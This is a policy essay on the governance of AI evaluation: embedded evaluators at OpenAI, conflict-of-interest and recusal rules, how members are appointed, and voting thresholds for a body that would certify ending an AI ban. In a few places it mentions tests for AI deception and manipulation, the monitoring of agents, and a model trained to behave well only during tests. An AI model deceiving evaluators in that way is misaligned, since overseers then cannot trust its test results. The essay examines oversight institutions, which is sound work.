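- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception and manipulation.
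- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs.

Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If Goodfire is acting as a consultant, its work should not count towards independent assessment, however useful it is. The Forum's letter would rule out an evaluator that has other significant business with an AI company.

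OpenAI also controls much of what the assessors can see. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the models' unedited reasoning. It can also read selected internal tests, many transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff members, whom it can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

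UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports similar limits for Apollo. OpenAI can withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, endanger security or expose intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest others.

The table compares these terms with the Forum's letter.

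| Subject | The Forum's letter | Terms of the November pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Equivalent to that of highly privileged employees | Transluce: selected models, tests and documents. Apollo: material relevant to agreed claims, models and periods |
| Conversations with staff | Candid and one-to-one with relevant staff | Apollo: only employees whom OpenAI has authorised |
| Redaction | Time-limited, and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety | Transluce: intellectual property and "other non-public information". Apollo: confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
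| Contact with the board | Prompt and unfiltered | Transluce: a board committee receives the unredacted findings and can hear disputes |
| Payment | None that depends on the findings | Transluce: no payment, but OpenAI covers computing and equipment |

Redaction terms can prevent an evaluator from publishing the evidence for its conclusions, even when it controls every word of those conclusions. Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models. If its most worrying result came from such a model, the public report would have to omit it, though OpenAI's board committee would see it. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

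Transluce takes a dispute with OpenAI first to its contact there, then to company executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go to the committee directly. Transluce describes the committee as independent, and the committee may well overrule an executive, but it is part of the foundation's governance. No outside arbitrator can order OpenAI to hand over a document.

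In the November pilot, Transluce and Apollo can tell readers when a restriction has affected their conclusions, an improvement on an earlier trial. For that trial, in July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

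### Employee-like access

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. Transluce states that its own access isn't comparable to an employee's. Apollo has called for access equal to an employee's and described the pilot as a first step towards broader rights.

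Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seemed to have permission to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so a worried employee would have to identify herself to her employer to speak to the assessors.

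The assessments are also narrower in scope. thezvi points out that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can use a set process to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its outside assurance work, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

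The reply is fair on the question of standards, since the Forum's letter was two months old and not binding on anyone, but it doesn't explain why an assessor needs approval to talk to a particular colleague. Companies legitimately worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, but a confidentiality agreement could address that without giving OpenAI a list of everyone the assessors had spoken to.

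The dispute became more bitter because OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, all of whom had been closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. According to thezvi's paraphrase, the company said they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. Given Altman's promise, he asked colleagues "Why are we having these conversations at all?" and said nobody had a good answer. All three consider the November terms a retreat from that promise.

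Without OpenAI's evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were justified, but the remaining employees may hesitate to talk to assessors either way. A certifying body would need a rule that protects anyone who gives it evidence, and its own staff would have to decide which evidence is relevant. If the developer decided, employees could be punished for a disclosure that the body considered essential.

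Anthropic announced its plan for embedded evaluators, some of them from Accenture, before OpenAI did. But TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reported in November that OpenAI seemed to be the first company to put the idea into practice. METR, an outside evaluator, published an assessment on 5 November of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

### Future access as leverage

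Bak-Coleman's remaining objection is that AEF-1 can't deal with the promise of future access. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if the company never mentions future access. The Forum's letter partly answers this by opposing retaliation, but its examples are litigation and lost funding, and a company can decline to renew an agreement without giving a reason.

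Transluce could be completing its report on OpenAI while negotiating with OpenAI over access for its next assessment. Its six-week pilot with OpenAI starts in early December 2026, so it should end around the middle of January 2027. The two organizations intend to follow it in early 2027 with a second assessment of about eight weeks, with broader access, but they haven't settled the details. METR is in a similar position because its second assessment depends on an unfinished agreement.

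Transluce's main protection is that it will publicly report which access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. That would make it embarrassing for OpenAI to punish a harsh report by narrowing the second assessment, but it wouldn't reveal whether Transluce had softened its wording to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

Financial auditors have faced the same pressure for much longer. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites research in which such incentives tilted auditors' findings towards what management wanted. It notes that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud.

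A certifying body would be less exposed to pressure from developers if its founding law guaranteed its access, because it would not need to be invited back. It might still need a developer to explain unfamiliar systems, so members should report any attempt to trade help for a softer finding.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act sets binding independence rules for notified bodies, the organisations that national authorities approve to check certain high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. Under Article 31, a notified body must be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, of any other operator with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors. Bak-Coleman found that AEF-1 lacks this restriction on competitors.

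Under Article 31 of the EU AI Act, a notified body's managers and assessors may not take part in designing, developing or marketing high-risk AI systems, or represent companies that do. The article also prohibits other activities that could compromise their judgement, particularly consultancy. Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron while selling it consulting services, would have breached a rule like this. The rule doesn't remove every commercial incentive, though, because providers can usually choose their notified body.

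The Act's scientific panel of independent experts more closely resembles a certifying body. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and can alert it to models that may pose serious risks. Under Article 68, the Commission selects the experts, who must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Each expert must publish a declaration of interests and may not seek or take instructions from anyone.

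Two features would transfer well to the certifying body. The independence requirement covers the whole industry, so nobody has to decide which developer a member's shares relate to. The ban on instructions would cover a minister as well as an AI company, which a financial disclosure form can't do. But the article doesn't mention safety organisations. An expert paid by a group campaigning for a ban would count as independent of providers, unless the AI Office's procedures for managing conflicts excluded her. A certifying body that copied the wording would therefore restrict ties to AI providers but not to groups that campaign against AI development.

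Europe has no equally detailed definition for the evaluators that AI companies hire. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out when developers need independent assessments, but in June 2026 the Commission was still asking experts what independence and qualifications such evaluators should have. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited them to a workshop planned for July. The AI Office has since presented a report on the workshop, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

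American proposals deal more with what happens when a certifier loses its independence. A 2025 version of California's Senate Bill 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence against some injury lawsuits. The attorney general could have withdrawn an organisation's designation if a material change compromised its independence from the AI industry.

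The power to withdraw recognition is useful because a certifier that starts out independent can lose its independence through a merger or a large contract. The legal defence is riskier. If developers could choose among several certifiers, they would have an incentive to pick the most lenient, and a lenient certificate would leave injured people with a weaker case in court. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. Governments could prevent developers from choosing the most lenient certifier by creating only one.

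### Evaluation by consent

Under voluntary arrangements, companies decide when to bring in outside assessors and what those assessors examine. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, says developers "may engage" assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence to them. Developers usually make those claims, so they also influence which questions assessors answer.

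A certifying body would have the opposite relationship with developers. A developer subject to a ban would need the body's approval to resume work, and could not get it by cancelling a pilot or choosing a friendlier evaluator. Suppose a developer has ten training runs relevant to its case and provides records for only seven. An embedded evaluator can examine the seven and report that three are missing. A certifying body could refuse to certify until it had seen all ten, and the developer would bear the consequences of the delay.

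Refusing to certify wouldn't work against every kind of concealment. A developer that had secretly trained a prohibited model might avoid the body, which could discover the training only if it had inspection powers. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can request access to a general-purpose model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed draft EU rules that define these means to include the model's weights, its hosting infrastructure and every level of access the provider gives its own employees. Under those rules, the Commission could demand much of the access that OpenAI's assessors have had to negotiate.

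In the November pilot, OpenAI can request redactions from a report about itself. If access were compulsory, the certifying body's own officials should decide what to withhold, under rules written in advance, and a developer that disagreed could appeal to a court or tribunal. The officials would need to protect trade secrets and dangerous technical details, especially because the body would hold those of several competing companies. A developer should also be able to report that an inspector owns shares in a rival, as OpenAI can when it screens Transluce's staff, but the body should decide whether to replace the inspector.

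## When should a member step aside, and what if most experts have ties?

Even a careful appointment process will miss some conflicts, and others will arise while members are serving. A member's spouse may take a job at an AI company, or a developer may submit evidence that the member helped produce. The certifying body therefore needs a recusal procedure. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, has had one for decades, and its critics have identified several ways such a procedure can fail.

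### Who raises the question, and who decides?

The FTC's rule, as reproduced on the legal website LegalFix, lets any participant in a proceeding file a motion to disqualify a commissioner. The participant must set out the grounds in detail, support them with affidavits, and file as soon as practicable after learning of them. The commissioner responds first. If she declines to step aside, the other commissioners decide without her.

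TechFreedom (2023), a technology policy think tank, called the FTC's rule on motions to disqualify a commissioner "effectively a dead letter". The rule sets no deadline for a decision and no test of its own, referring only to the legal standards that apply to the proceeding. TechFreedom also argued that commissioners who have brought a case together tend to reject these motions without really considering them. In its *Petition for Rulemaking* (2023), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked the FTC to require formal consultation with its ethics lawyers, and written public reasons whenever a commissioner refuses to step aside. The Lexington Institute (2023) wanted the ethics official's findings published as well. The Chamber represents businesses that the FTC can investigate, and they would benefit from an easier way to remove a commissioner, but its two requests would be just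 as useful to a consumer group.

Members of the certifying body would be even worse placed to judge one another. If the vote looked close, they would have a reason to keep colleagues who agreed with them and remove those who didn't. The chair would have the same problem. An ethics officer could investigate more neutrally, but she would work for the body and might hesitate to recommend removing its best-known member. It would be better for the ethics officer to investigate and publish a recommendation, and for three outsiders to decide within, say, 30 days. Retired judges would suit this job, because it would require understanding shareholdings and employment contracts rather than AI.

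A member who knows of grounds for disqualification should step aside without waiting for someone to file a motion. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Disqualification of presiding officer* (1991) requires this of officers in certain federal hearings, and the certifying body could impose the same duty. The outsiders should also confirm voluntary recusals, because a member could claim a minor conflict to avoid a difficult vote.

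The body would also need to check what members report. *Relationships with Industry and Other Entities* (2025) describes a fairly thorough system that the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology use for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. Panellists announce any new ties at the start of each meeting, and staff review them every 90 days. Every six months, staff also search Open Payments, a US government database of payments to doctors, for ties that panellists left out. The certifying body would need a similar register, in which AI developers and organisations that campaign on the ban report their payments to experts.

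Separate organisations can each manage a conflict without anyone considering a person's roles together. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, makes this point about Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI researcher, who chaired a report commissioned by the British government and leads a project funded by a programme whose advisory board he joined. Kahl complains that the public record doesn't show anyone checking these roles together. The certifying body's ethics officer should therefore see a member's full list of positions, including unpaid ones.

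### What test should they apply?

For money and close relationships, the outsiders could apply the body's own definitions of a conflict and an appearance issue. Opinions are harder to judge, as the FTC found in 1978. It was considering industry-wide rules on television advertising to children, and its chairman, Michael Pertschuk, had already expressed strong opinions on factual questions the commission might have to settle. One was whether young children understand the commercial purpose of advertisements, according to *Decisional Officials' Participation in Rulemaking Proceedings* (1980) from ACUS, the federal agency that advises on administrative procedure.

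Advertising and toy industry associations asked him to withdraw. He refused, partly because his remarks had concerned the policy issue and not the associations, and five days later the other commissioners agreed with him. The associations went to court, but the appeals judges let him stay (the decision is on Justia). They held that an official in such a proceeding should be disqualified only on clear and convincing evidence of an "unalterably closed mind" on critical matters.

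That test protects officials from losing their posts for having campaigned for a policy. It is too lenient for a certifying body, because a member with a closed mind could pass it by saying she is open to persuasion. The outsiders could instead compare a member's conduct with a statement she wrote before her appointment, setting out which findings would lead her to vote each way. If she had promised to accept a particular test result and then dismissed it without giving a reason, they would have enough evidence of a closed mind to require her to respond.

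The associations also filed the Pertschuk challenge shortly after the FTC announced the proceeding, before anyone could have identified the factual disputes. The certifying body should settle general objections to a member's views at appointment, and allow a later recusal request only if it rests on something new.

The body should then publish each request, the interest involved, its approximate size, the decision and the reasons. The AHA/ACC guidelines list recusals by author and section, so a reader can see who didn't vote on a given recommendation. By contrast, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) found in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the first report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, included no declarations of individual members' interests. Ahmed (September 2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of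 Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the UN had acknowledged conflicts after Byline Times investigated the panel's links to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Why most conflicts need settling at appointment

Recusal works well when a conflict affects only part of a member's work. Bak-Coleman reports that a researcher consulted for OpenAI, contributed to the safety documentation for its GPT-4o model, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. If he sat on a certifying body, he could step aside whenever that model came up and take part in the rest of the body's work.

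Shares in OpenAI would be a different matter, because the final vote and most of the votes leading up to it would affect their value. For example, a decision that a test for deception was reliable, or that a security standard was adequate, would make a certificate more likely. A member who had to step aside from all of these votes could not do the job.

The body should therefore remove financial conflicts before appointment and prohibit new ones during the term, as the AHA/ACC procedures do. Panellists under those procedures can't take on new relevant ties between joining a panel and the publication of its guideline. Recusal would then cover changes outside a member's control, such as an inheritance or a spouse's new job, and evidence the member was personally involved in.

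A promise of independence would not be enough. The UN panel's nominees included a head of research at Google DeepMind and a Microsoft scientist, according to the Slovak news agency SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN*. The UN secretary-general said all members would serve in a personal capacity, independently of any company. That may be tolerable for a panel that writes reports, but an employee on a certifying body would still be paid by a company waiting for permission to resume development.

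### How many experts have no ties?

Strict rules at appointment can work only if enough qualified people meet them, and the evidence on this is indirect. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) examined the websites and CVs of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 135 who worked on AI, 48 had received grants or awards directly from large technology companies, 35 had not, and 52 had made too little information public to tell. So between 26% and 64% had no such funding.

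Ties were much more common under a broader definition that included doctoral funding and past jobs. Among computer science professors whose records were complete enough to classify, 125 of 148 (84%) had some financial tie. But this count covered whole careers, so it would include an internship 20 years earlier, which is no reason for the certifying body to exclude someone. The study didn't cover shareholdings, however, and it predates the rapid growth of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

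Counts based on publications also make the field look heavily conflicted. Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* (2022) cites an analysis finding that nearly 80% of highly cited machine learning papers from 2018–19 had corporate ties. A paper counted if even one co-author was from a company, so the share of individual researchers with ties would have been lower.

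In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) studied 295 papers in leading journals and found that 49% of the papers but only 21% of their 1,210 authors had recent industry ties. Authors with six or more of these papers almost always had a tie, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support. If AI research follows the same pattern, a certifying body that recruited only famous researchers would conclude that every expert had a conflict, while one that searched further would find plenty of candidates without ties.

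Some of those candidates would turn out to have ties. Of the papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had authors with ties that the journals' rules covered. The researchers also compared public records with journal editors' CVs, and the records showed only 14% of the years in which companies had funded the editors.

A more optimistic view, published in Fortune (2026), is that cybersecurity firms, major audit firms, and evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research already have much of the expertise needed to assess AI. That is plausible, but their staff may still have conflicts of interest. Apollo charges AI companies for its work, and a large audit firm may sell them other services.

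The certifying body would need only 14 people, eleven members and three substitutes. In 2020 the four universities alone had 35 AI professors with no recorded direct funding. Many of them would lack the right knowledge, hold shares or refuse the job. Even so, the body could probably find enough members without ties if it searched beyond the best-known experts and paid properly.

### Selling shares

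The simplest remedy for shares listed on a stock exchange is to sell them. Under the AHA/ACC procedures, a panellist who does so no longer has the tie, and the usual six-month look-back doesn't apply. The certifying body could adopt the same rule, because someone who has sold their shares gains nothing if the price later rises.

Many AI researchers own shares in private companies, which they may be able to sell only when the company arranges it. A blind trust, in which a trustee manages the assets without telling the owner what they are, doesn't help much with these shares, because the member knows what she put in and, if the trustee can't find a buyer, knows the trust still holds it. The trust removes the conflict only after the trustee has sold the shares and reinvested the money.

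A contract that fixes the price would work better. Suppose a candidate's private shares are worth $4 million, and an investor agrees at her appointment to pay her that sum whenever a sale becomes possible. If a certificate then raises the shares' value, the investor gets the gain. The buyer must not be the AI company. The company could offer a generous price to a candidate it liked, and if it still owed her the money when she voted, she would have a reason to keep it solvent. An independent valuer should set the price, because a 25% discount would cost her $1 million and might lead her to decline the post.

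Unvested shares, which an employee receives only if she stays until a set date, need a different rule. She would have to resign to join the body, and would normally lose the shares when she did. But the company could waive the condition as a parting gift. She should leave on the company's ordinary terms, and any special payment should disqualify her.

The body should require members to sell their shares even if they offer to pledge the gains to charity. A pledge would remove the personal profit, but a member who cared about the charity would still want the shares to rise.

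### Experts who testify but don't vote

The AHA/ACC procedures bar industry employees from guideline panels and require at least 51% of each panel to be free of relevant ties. Members with ties can speak on every topic but can't vote where they have an interest. All votes are in writing, and the chair and a staff adviser check that nobody voted who shouldn't have.

Having members step aside only from votes related to their ties suits a document with dozens of separate recommendations, because a cardiologist with ties to the maker of a blood thinner can still vote on exercise. The committee that oversees the panels votes on each guideline as a whole, and the procedures disregard its members' ties for that vote. A vote to end the ban would be much more like this final approval than like a vote on one recommendation, but the certifying body couldn't safely copy the exemption. The exemption is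 safer for a guideline because other people have already voted on each part under the stricter rules.

Copying the 51% rule would also leave too few voters. On a panel of 11, six members could vote and five could only join the discussion. If certification needed two-thirds of those voting, four people could end the ban.

People who can't vote may still persuade those who can. AHA/ACC chairs can ask any member who seems to have undue influence to leave the discussion, whether or not she has a tie, but a chair may not notice a persuasive colleague's influence. The certifying body should instead treat conflicted experts as witnesses. They would give evidence in a recorded session, answer questions from members and from witnesses who disagree with them, and leave before the members deliberate. An AI company's engineer, for example, could explain how a system works but would take no part in deciding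 whether it is safe.

The body could then ask independent reviewers to check their evidence. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda whose authors disclosed financial and institutional interests, went through such a review at RAND, an American research institute. The reviewers had no financial interest in organisations that the recommendations could affect. They read the disclosures first, then assessed whether the method could have favoured the conflicted parties and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. This makes reviewers look for bias towards the conflicted parties, but it works only if the body can find reviewers who understand the subject.

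### Waivers and experts from other fields

If the body still couldn't find someone with an essential skill, it could grant a waiver. The FDA can waive an adviser's conflict when the need for her expertise outweighs it, but a certifying body short of experts could meet that test almost every time. A fixed limit would work better. The founding law could allow waivers for no more than two of the 11 seats, prohibit them for current employees of developers or campaign groups, and require the body to publish each waiver before the appointment.

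The body could also recruit from fields with long experience of dangerous technology. Specialists in nuclear or aviation safety know how to examine a company's argument that a system is safe, find the assumptions it depends on and ask what would happen if one failed. Fewer of them are likely to own large stakes in AI companies, but they should answer the same questions as other candidates, especially since AI companies buy nuclear power.

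Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, gives a reason not to rely too heavily on experts from other fields. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an audit team needs expertise matching the development team's, role for role, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. An aviation inspector, for example, couldn't tell whether a developer had trained a model to behave well only during tests.

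But Chiodo's standard applies to the people doing the investigation, so the body's staff could meet it even if some voting members did not. A panel might combine six AI specialists with five members from statistics, security and safety engineering. The staff would need screening as strict as the members', because the non-specialist members would depend on the staff's explanations.

### How recusals change the result

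Recusals can also change the number of votes needed to certify. Suppose the rule for a panel of 11 is either "two-thirds of those voting" or "eight of eleven seats". Both rules require eight votes when everyone votes. If one member steps aside, the first requires seven votes and the second still requires eight.

Under the first rule, if three members step aside, six of the remaining eight must vote to certify. With a weak case (a 40% chance that each member votes to certify), the probability is:

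C(8, 6) × 0.4^6 × 0.6^2 + C(8, 7) × 0.4^7 × 0.6 + 0.4^8 ≈ 5%

Under the second rule, all eight must vote to certify, which has a probability of 0.4^8, or about 0.07%. The table also includes a strong case, in which each member has a 60% chance of voting to certify.

| Members stepping aside | Votes needed: two-thirds of those voting | Weak case certified | Strong case certified | Votes needed: eight of eleven seats | Weak case certified | Strong case certified |
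|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 of 11 | 2.9% | 30% | 8 of 11 | 2.9% | 30% |
| 1 | 7 of 10 | 5.5% | 38% | 8 of 10 | 1.2% | 17% |
| 2 | 6 of 9 | 9.9% | 48% | 8 of 9 | 0.4% | 7% |
| 3 | 6 of 8 | 5.0% | 32% | 8 of 8 | 0.07% | 1.7% |

If certification requires eight of the 11 seats, a recusal has the same effect as a vote against certifying. Opponents could therefore challenge members instead of persuading them, and three successful challenges would make even a strong case almost certain to fail. A campaign group, a government behind in the race or a company with a product to protect could all use this tactic.

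Under the two-thirds rule, one or two recusals would help supporters of certification. A weak case would be more than three times as likely to succeed with nine members as with 11. This is partly due to rounding, which is why a third recusal would reduce that likelihood again.

Removing biased members can make a wrong certificate more likely. Suppose each of the 11 members has a 40% chance of supporting a weak case, except for two whose interests raise their chance to 60%. If those two vote, the chance of certification is about 4.8%. If they step aside and the rule is two-thirds of those voting, it rises to 9.9%. If two members without conflicts replace them, it falls to 2.9%. These figures leave out any influence the two have on their colleagues, so they don't justify letting conflicted members vote, but they do mean that the body needs to fill the empty seats.

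The body could replace members who step aside with alternates, who would follow the same conflict rules, attend every session from the start, and vote only if they replaced a member. The order in which they serve should be drawn by lot in advance, so that nobody could demand a recusal to bring in a particular replacement. If each of the 11 members had a 10% chance of having to step aside during the process, three alternates would be enough about 98% of the time. But a single event could disqualify several members at once, such as an AI company buying a firm that several of their spouses worked for.

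A quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part for a vote to count, would prevent a very small group from deciding. Without one, a two-thirds rule would allow two members out of three to end the ban, and they would certify the weak case 35% of the time. But a quorum of nine without alternates would give opponents another reason to demand recusals, because three recusals would stop the vote. The founding law could instead require all 11 seats to be filled for a vote on certification, and set a deadline for appointing a replacement if the alternates run out. Participants should also have to raise known conflicts by a fixed date before the vote, so that nobody can save a challenge for the final week. The FTC's rule on early filing has a similar aim.

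## How should members be chosen, and how long should they serve?

Conflict and recusal rules limit who may vote on ending the ban, but someone must still choose the 11 members and decide when they leave. An appointer who can't choose an AI company's shareholder can still choose a researcher whose opinions suit the appointer. Term length also matters because it determines how many seats each government can fill.

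### Four existing models

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, makes binding decisions, as the certifying body would. The other three models only advise: the American committees governed by the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the UN's scientific panel on AI, and the scientific panel under the EU AI Act. The table compares their founding rules. The NRC's are in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, the UN panel's are in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), and the EU panel's are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025).

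| Body | Size | Who appoints | Limits on membership | Term and renewal | Disclosure of interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | 5 | The president, with the Senate's consent | At most 3 from one party; US citizens only; no other job | 5 years, with one term ending each year; no bar on reappointment | No rule in the founding statute; federal ethics law applies |
| Committees under the Federal Advisory Committee Act | Varies; 11 core voting members on the FDA's opioid committees | Usually the agency that wants advice | "Fairly balanced" points of view | Varies; up to 4 years at the FDA | Depends on ethics law and the agency's rules |
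| UN panel | 40 | The General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list | At most 2 from one country or employer; no UN staff | 3 years, all ending together; no rule on renewal | At nomination and throughout the term, but with no duty to publish |
| EU panel | Up to 60 | The European Commission | Normally 1 to 3 from each country in the European Economic Area; no employees of AI providers | 2 years, all ending together; no limit on renewals | Public declarations, with updates when circumstances change |

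The NRC's party limit prevents a president from filling all five seats with members of his own party, but he can still choose members of the other party who agree with him. Party membership would also be a poor guide to views on AI, and an international body couldn't use it at all. A limit on career backgrounds would work better. For example, the rules could allow no more than three of the 11 members to have worked for AI developers in the previous ten years, and no more than three for safety organisations.

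The NRC's statute doesn't require commissioners to know anything about nuclear power. Congress set stricter requirements for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites. Under the U.S. Code's *Establishment* section for that board, its five members must be "respected experts in the field of nuclear safety" and can't have a significant financial relationship with the department. As at the NRC, no more than three members can belong to the same party. The certifying body's law could combine these tests of expertise, independence and party balance.

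The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires advisory committees to be balanced "in terms of the points of view represented", but does not list which ones. An agency could therefore balance a committee between two schools of thought that both favour its preferred answer. American judges have disagreed about whether courts can enforce this requirement. If the certifying body's law used the same phrase, it would need to name the disagreements the panel should reflect, such as whether current alignment methods could work on superintelligence.

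The General Assembly formally appoints the UN panel, but the secretary-general has most of the power because he recommends only 40 names for the 40 seats. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the 40 came from more than 2,600 candidates after an "independent review" by the International Telecommunication Union, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and UNESCO, all of which belong to the UN system. According to the Inquirer, the Trump administration objected to "the nontransparent way" in which the UN chose the panel. The administration also opposed international authority over AI, so a better procedure might not have satisfied it. Even so, a certifying body would be easier to defend if it published its criteria, its shortlist and the reasons for each choice.

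### Who should appoint?

A single appointer can choose members quickly and is easy to hold responsible. The European Commission chooses the EU panel's members, decides whether to renew them, and picks which of them work on each task. This is tolerable because the panel advises the Commission, which bears the consequences of bad advice. A certifying body would decide whether AI development may resume, and its appointer might already have taken a position on that question, so one government or agency shouldn't choose all its members.

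**Split appointment** gives each of several governments or institutions some of the seats. Suppose the United States and China each appoint four of 11 members, other states appoint three, and certification needs eight votes. Either country's four appointees could then block certification by voting together, because only seven votes would remain. This would reproduce the veto that MIRI's draft agreement gives the two governments. Under an eight-vote rule, no appointer should fill more than three seats, which requires at least four appointers.

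Splitting the seats also encourages each appointer to choose loyal people, because it expects the others to do the same. A joint vote on every candidate would discourage this. Article III of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty, by Yudkowsky and Soares, requires a two-thirds majority of a council of five permanent and ten elected members to appoint the head of the agency. Any six members could block a candidate, but the five permanent members could not do so on their own. Candidates would therefore need support from several groups of states.

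Joint approval can lead to deadlock. If the certifying body needed all its seats filled before it could vote, a government that wanted to prolong the ban could reject every candidate. The founding law should set a deadline for approval, after which a random draw from the remaining qualified candidates fills the seat.

Under **nomination by academies**, national academies of science would propose, say, three candidates for each seat, and governments would choose among them. Academies judge competence better than ministries do, and their lists would keep out unqualified political allies. But academies tend to honour established researchers, many of whom have taken industry money. Some academies also depend heavily on their governments, and China's main one is a state institution. Academies would be more useful as one source of names than as the only source.

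**A random draw** would select members from a pool of candidates who had already passed the tests of expertise and independence. Nobody could then arrange for a particular person to get a seat, and no member would owe her seat to a government. The EU already has something like this pool, a reserve list of qualified applicants who were not appointed, from which the Commission can choose replacements.

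Choosing members by lot does not correct bias in the pool, and chance can make it worse. Suppose 18 of 60 candidates lean towards ending the ban. On average, they would get 3.3 of the 11 seats, but about 6% of draws would give them a majority. The body could reduce that risk by dividing the pool into groups, for example by technical field, nationality and career history, and drawing a fixed number from each.

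The pool would then become the main target for anyone who wanted to influence the decision. To protect it, academies, governments, universities and the public could all nominate candidates, and people with no power to nominate could check their qualifications. Each major group of states could also reject, say, five names without giving reasons, as lawyers in some countries can reject jurors. This would let governments exclude the candidates they trusted least without letting them choose the members.

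### Neutrals or declared partisans?

The body could look for 11 people without strong commitments, or it could openly give seats to both sides and let them argue.

The argument for neutral members is that the verdict should depend on the evidence rather than on who holds the seats. Members who represent a side may bargain, or vote as their organisations expect. At the FDA, whether a member was a consumer or patient representative predicted votes better than financial ties did. If the same were true of seats reserved for AI developers and safety organisations, those members' votes would be largely predictable, and the remaining members would decide the result.

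Reserving equal numbers of seats for the two sides wouldn't treat them equally either. Suppose that two of the 11 members always vote to certify, two always vote against, and the other seven are neutral. As in the earlier examples, each neutral member has a 40% chance of supporting a weak case and a 60% chance of supporting a strong one.

| Panel | Weak case, 6 votes needed | Strong case, 6 votes needed | Weak case, 8 votes needed | Strong case, 8 votes needed |
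|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 neutrals | 25% | 75% | 3% | 30% |
| 7 neutrals, 2 fixed supporters, 2 fixed opponents | 29% | 71% | 2% | 16% |

Reserving two seats for each side makes little difference under a simple majority, because the fixed votes cancel out. When certification needs eight votes, the reserved seats tilt the panel towards refusal, because six of the seven neutrals would have to agree. The chance of certifying a strong case then falls by almost half.

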